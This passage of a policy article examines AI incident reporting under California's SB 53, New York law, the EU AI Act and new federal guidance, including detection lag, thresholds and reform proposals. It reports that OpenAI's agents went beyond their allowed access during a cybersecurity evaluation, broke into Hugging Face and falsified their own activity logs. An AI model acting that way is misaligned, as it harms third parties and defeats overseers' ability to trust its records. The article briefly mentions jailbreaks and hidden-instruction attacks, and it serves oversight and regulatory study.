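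Other provisions could shorten the detection lag. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Act and the Code of Practice require providers to monitor their products after release, using both internal and external data, but do not specify a method. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. The companies write these frameworks themselves, so the laws do not set a common standard for how quickly they should detect an incident.

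The two state laws also don't require developers to report when they discovered an incident. The reporting forms must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Without the discovery date, an official who receives a report 60 days after an incident cannot tell whether the developer took 59 days to notice and one to report, or noticed at once and missed the deadline. The agencies could fix this by adding a question about the discovery date to the form.

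### Why most fraud and image abuse does not count

In both states, a catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

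Ingrid's $6,000 is far below this threshold, as is nearly all known AI fraud. The losses in all the AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 add up to less than the laws require for one incident. Even a $2 billion fraud would probably not count if people directed it and used the model only to write messages or clone voices.

Dedicated voice-cloning programs and "nudify" apps are also unlikely to be frontier models, since the definition requires a model designed for many different tasks. Sexual deepfakes can do victims severe and lasting harm without causing the deaths, physical injuries or property damage that the state laws count. Other American laws, such as the Take It Down Act, deal with part of this problem, but that act puts its duty on the platform hosting the image.

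The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have met the threshold either, because it had fewer than 50 victims and did not fit any of the three roles.

The EU's threshold is much lower, since a single death can meet it. A sexual deepfake might also qualify as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. But the provider would first have to learn of the image and connect it to its own model, which seldom happens. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU definition excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

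General American disclosure laws also do not require developers to report every misuse of their AI. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a data breach exposes certain personal information. Neither duty applies to a developer when someone uses its AI to make a scam phone call.

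#### Two channels for the public

California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. A victim of fraud could send in a report, but the fraud would almost certainly fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a way for people to contact it. This less prominent provision may be more useful for reporting misuse, because someone who receives threatening messages written by a known chatbot could alert the company directly. However, the victim has to know which company to write to, and the provision does not require the developer to answer, investigate or count the reports it receives.

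### The Hugging Face incident

The laws had their first prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Although this was a failure of OpenAI's own evaluation and not misuse by a customer, it shows where the reporting thresholds lie.

OpenAI notified the European authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the AI Act required this, but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future.

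California's officials reached a different conclusion under their own law, SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The first three kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't fit, because nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is more debatable. Outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer. The exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and this one was testing cybersecurity skills. The decision may therefore have depended on whether the deception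 "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe, which is largely a matter of judgement.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leadership had opposed that bill, but by August 2026 the company was asking California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

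Nobody outside OpenAI can yet calculate how long the company took to notice the problem, even though this was the most closely studied AI incident of the year. Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May. But OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and responded.

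Several other incidents came to light in the following weeks, and SB 53 did not cover them either. In one, from May, agents linked to OpenAI took over a German website, and the public learned about it only through Reuters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If no incident has met the threshold, a company could have complied without sending a report.

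### Federal arrangements since October 2026

In September 2026, no federal law generally required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to Merken and Scarcella. The following month, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Because the task force made its demand before that process existed, it is unclear what would happen to a developer that did not report an incident.

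The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary guidance, together with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, on incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the Hugging Face case would very probably qualify.

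Most misuse would not meet the definition, because the agent does what someone tells it to do. The definition excludes incidents caused mainly by an adversary, such as one who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The task force's own process is meant to be broader and include hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards. It is unclear whether the process will include ordinary fraud.

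The guidance also covers near misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. Developers can share reports of control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance also advises developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the root cause before restarting a system. Keeping such logs of customers' use could help with misuse too, because an investigator could then trace a fraud that surfaced months later.

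A federal standard could eventually replace some of the state duties. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a suitable federal standard instead. New York has a similar rule, but developers that use it must send the state a copy of every report.

### What happens when companies must report

Medical devices provide a longer record of how companies behave under a reporting duty. American manufacturers generally must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million such reports from 2019 to 2022.

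About 71% of reports arrived on time. Another 4.5% took between 31 days and six months, and 9% took longer than that. The rest had missing or unusable dates. Among reports with usable dates, about one in six was late, compared with one in ten from the drug companies that Ma and colleagues studied, which had only 15 days to report.

These figures leave out the time manufacturers took to learn of a problem and the events they never reported. But they suggest that a legal deadline gets companies to report most known cases on time, though a substantial minority still arrive very late. AI developers may do better, because there are only a handful of them and a missed report could become a scandal, or worse, because the definitions are new and untested in court.

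A report can also arrive on time but be of little use, as the gaps in the FDA's records of AI devices show. The short description that the state laws require could easily have the same problem.

Penalties give companies some reason to comply. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue may worry more about the embarrassment of a missed report than about the fine.

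### Proposals for wider reporting

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), concludes that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Researchers have suggested several ways to widen these laws, most of which involve a trade-off between the number of reports and their quality.

#### Near misses and lower thresholds

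In September 2026, the AI governance research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in response to the Hugging Face incident. The paper calls for mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would lead to an independent investigation. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failure, and regulators would check that they had done so and share the lessons with other companies.

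*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents. For misuse, a near miss might be an attempted fraud that the developer stopped by closing the account before any victim paid. Reports of such cases could warn other developers about a new method before it caused losses.

The main objection is the volume of reports. Suppose developers sent an agency 50,000 near-miss reports a year, and each took half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 25,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 15 employees. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can produce so many low-priority reports that regulators miss real threats, and that AI regulators have small budgets. They recommend making reports mandatory only for a narrow set of severe events at first, then revising the list as evidence accumulates.

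The American child protection hotline has already had this problem with Amazon's reports about its training data. A near-miss rule would need to specify what makes a report useful, such as a new method or a failed safeguard, instead of requiring a report for every banned account. For common kinds of misuse, a quarterly count by category would take much less work to produce and read than thousands of separate reports, and would show trends better.

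#### Protection for companies that report

A candid report may describe what went wrong and when the company found out. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly this information. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to report as little as the law allows.

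GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and honestly. Gailmard and colleagues list precedents in other industries. For example, people who report safety problems to NASA's aviation scheme are protected from civil liability and from penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate.

However, the aviation scheme mainly protects individual pilots and other staff, while an AI safe harbour would protect a large company. If the safe harbour were too generous, a negligent developer could escape a victim's claim by filing a report. A narrower version could stop courts from using the report as evidence but still let them use the underlying logs and emails. Victims would lose little, and the company would have less reason to keep the report vague.

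Employees are another source of information. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These rules could reveal an incident that managers had decided not to report, but they may not protect an employee who reports a wave of ordinary fraud.

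#### Confidentiality

California and New York both keep individual reports out of public records. This protects trade secrets, avoids revealing security weaknesses and encourages developers to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the system. The yearly summaries will be anonymous, but there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could easily identify the company, so the agencies may publish little more than the number of reports.

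That number would still be more useful if the agencies also published the median detection lag and the median time from discovery to report, neither of which would reveal trade secrets. But with only two or three incidents a year, medians would mean little, and the agencies might have to combine several years of data.

#### Reports from users and victims

Wei and Heim compare nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discuss combining mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a similar mix, in which developers must report the most severe events and users can report lesser harms. Of all the proposals, this one is the most relevant to detection lag, because users could report a harm before the developer notices it.

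Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that people underreport through voluntary channels even when the law protects them, and many reports are incomplete. A channel open only to users would also exclude people like Ingrid. Wei and Heim include victims among those who could report.

Gailmard and colleagues suggest extending existing systems where possible, to avoid adding another form. For fraud, this could mean adding questions about AI to the FBI's complaint form and forwarding the relevant messages, recordings and account details to developers. This material would contain private information about victims and suspects, so the law would have to limit what developers could keep and what else they could use it for.

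GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. This would matter here too, because an FBI referral is of little use if the developer has already deleted the relevant logs.
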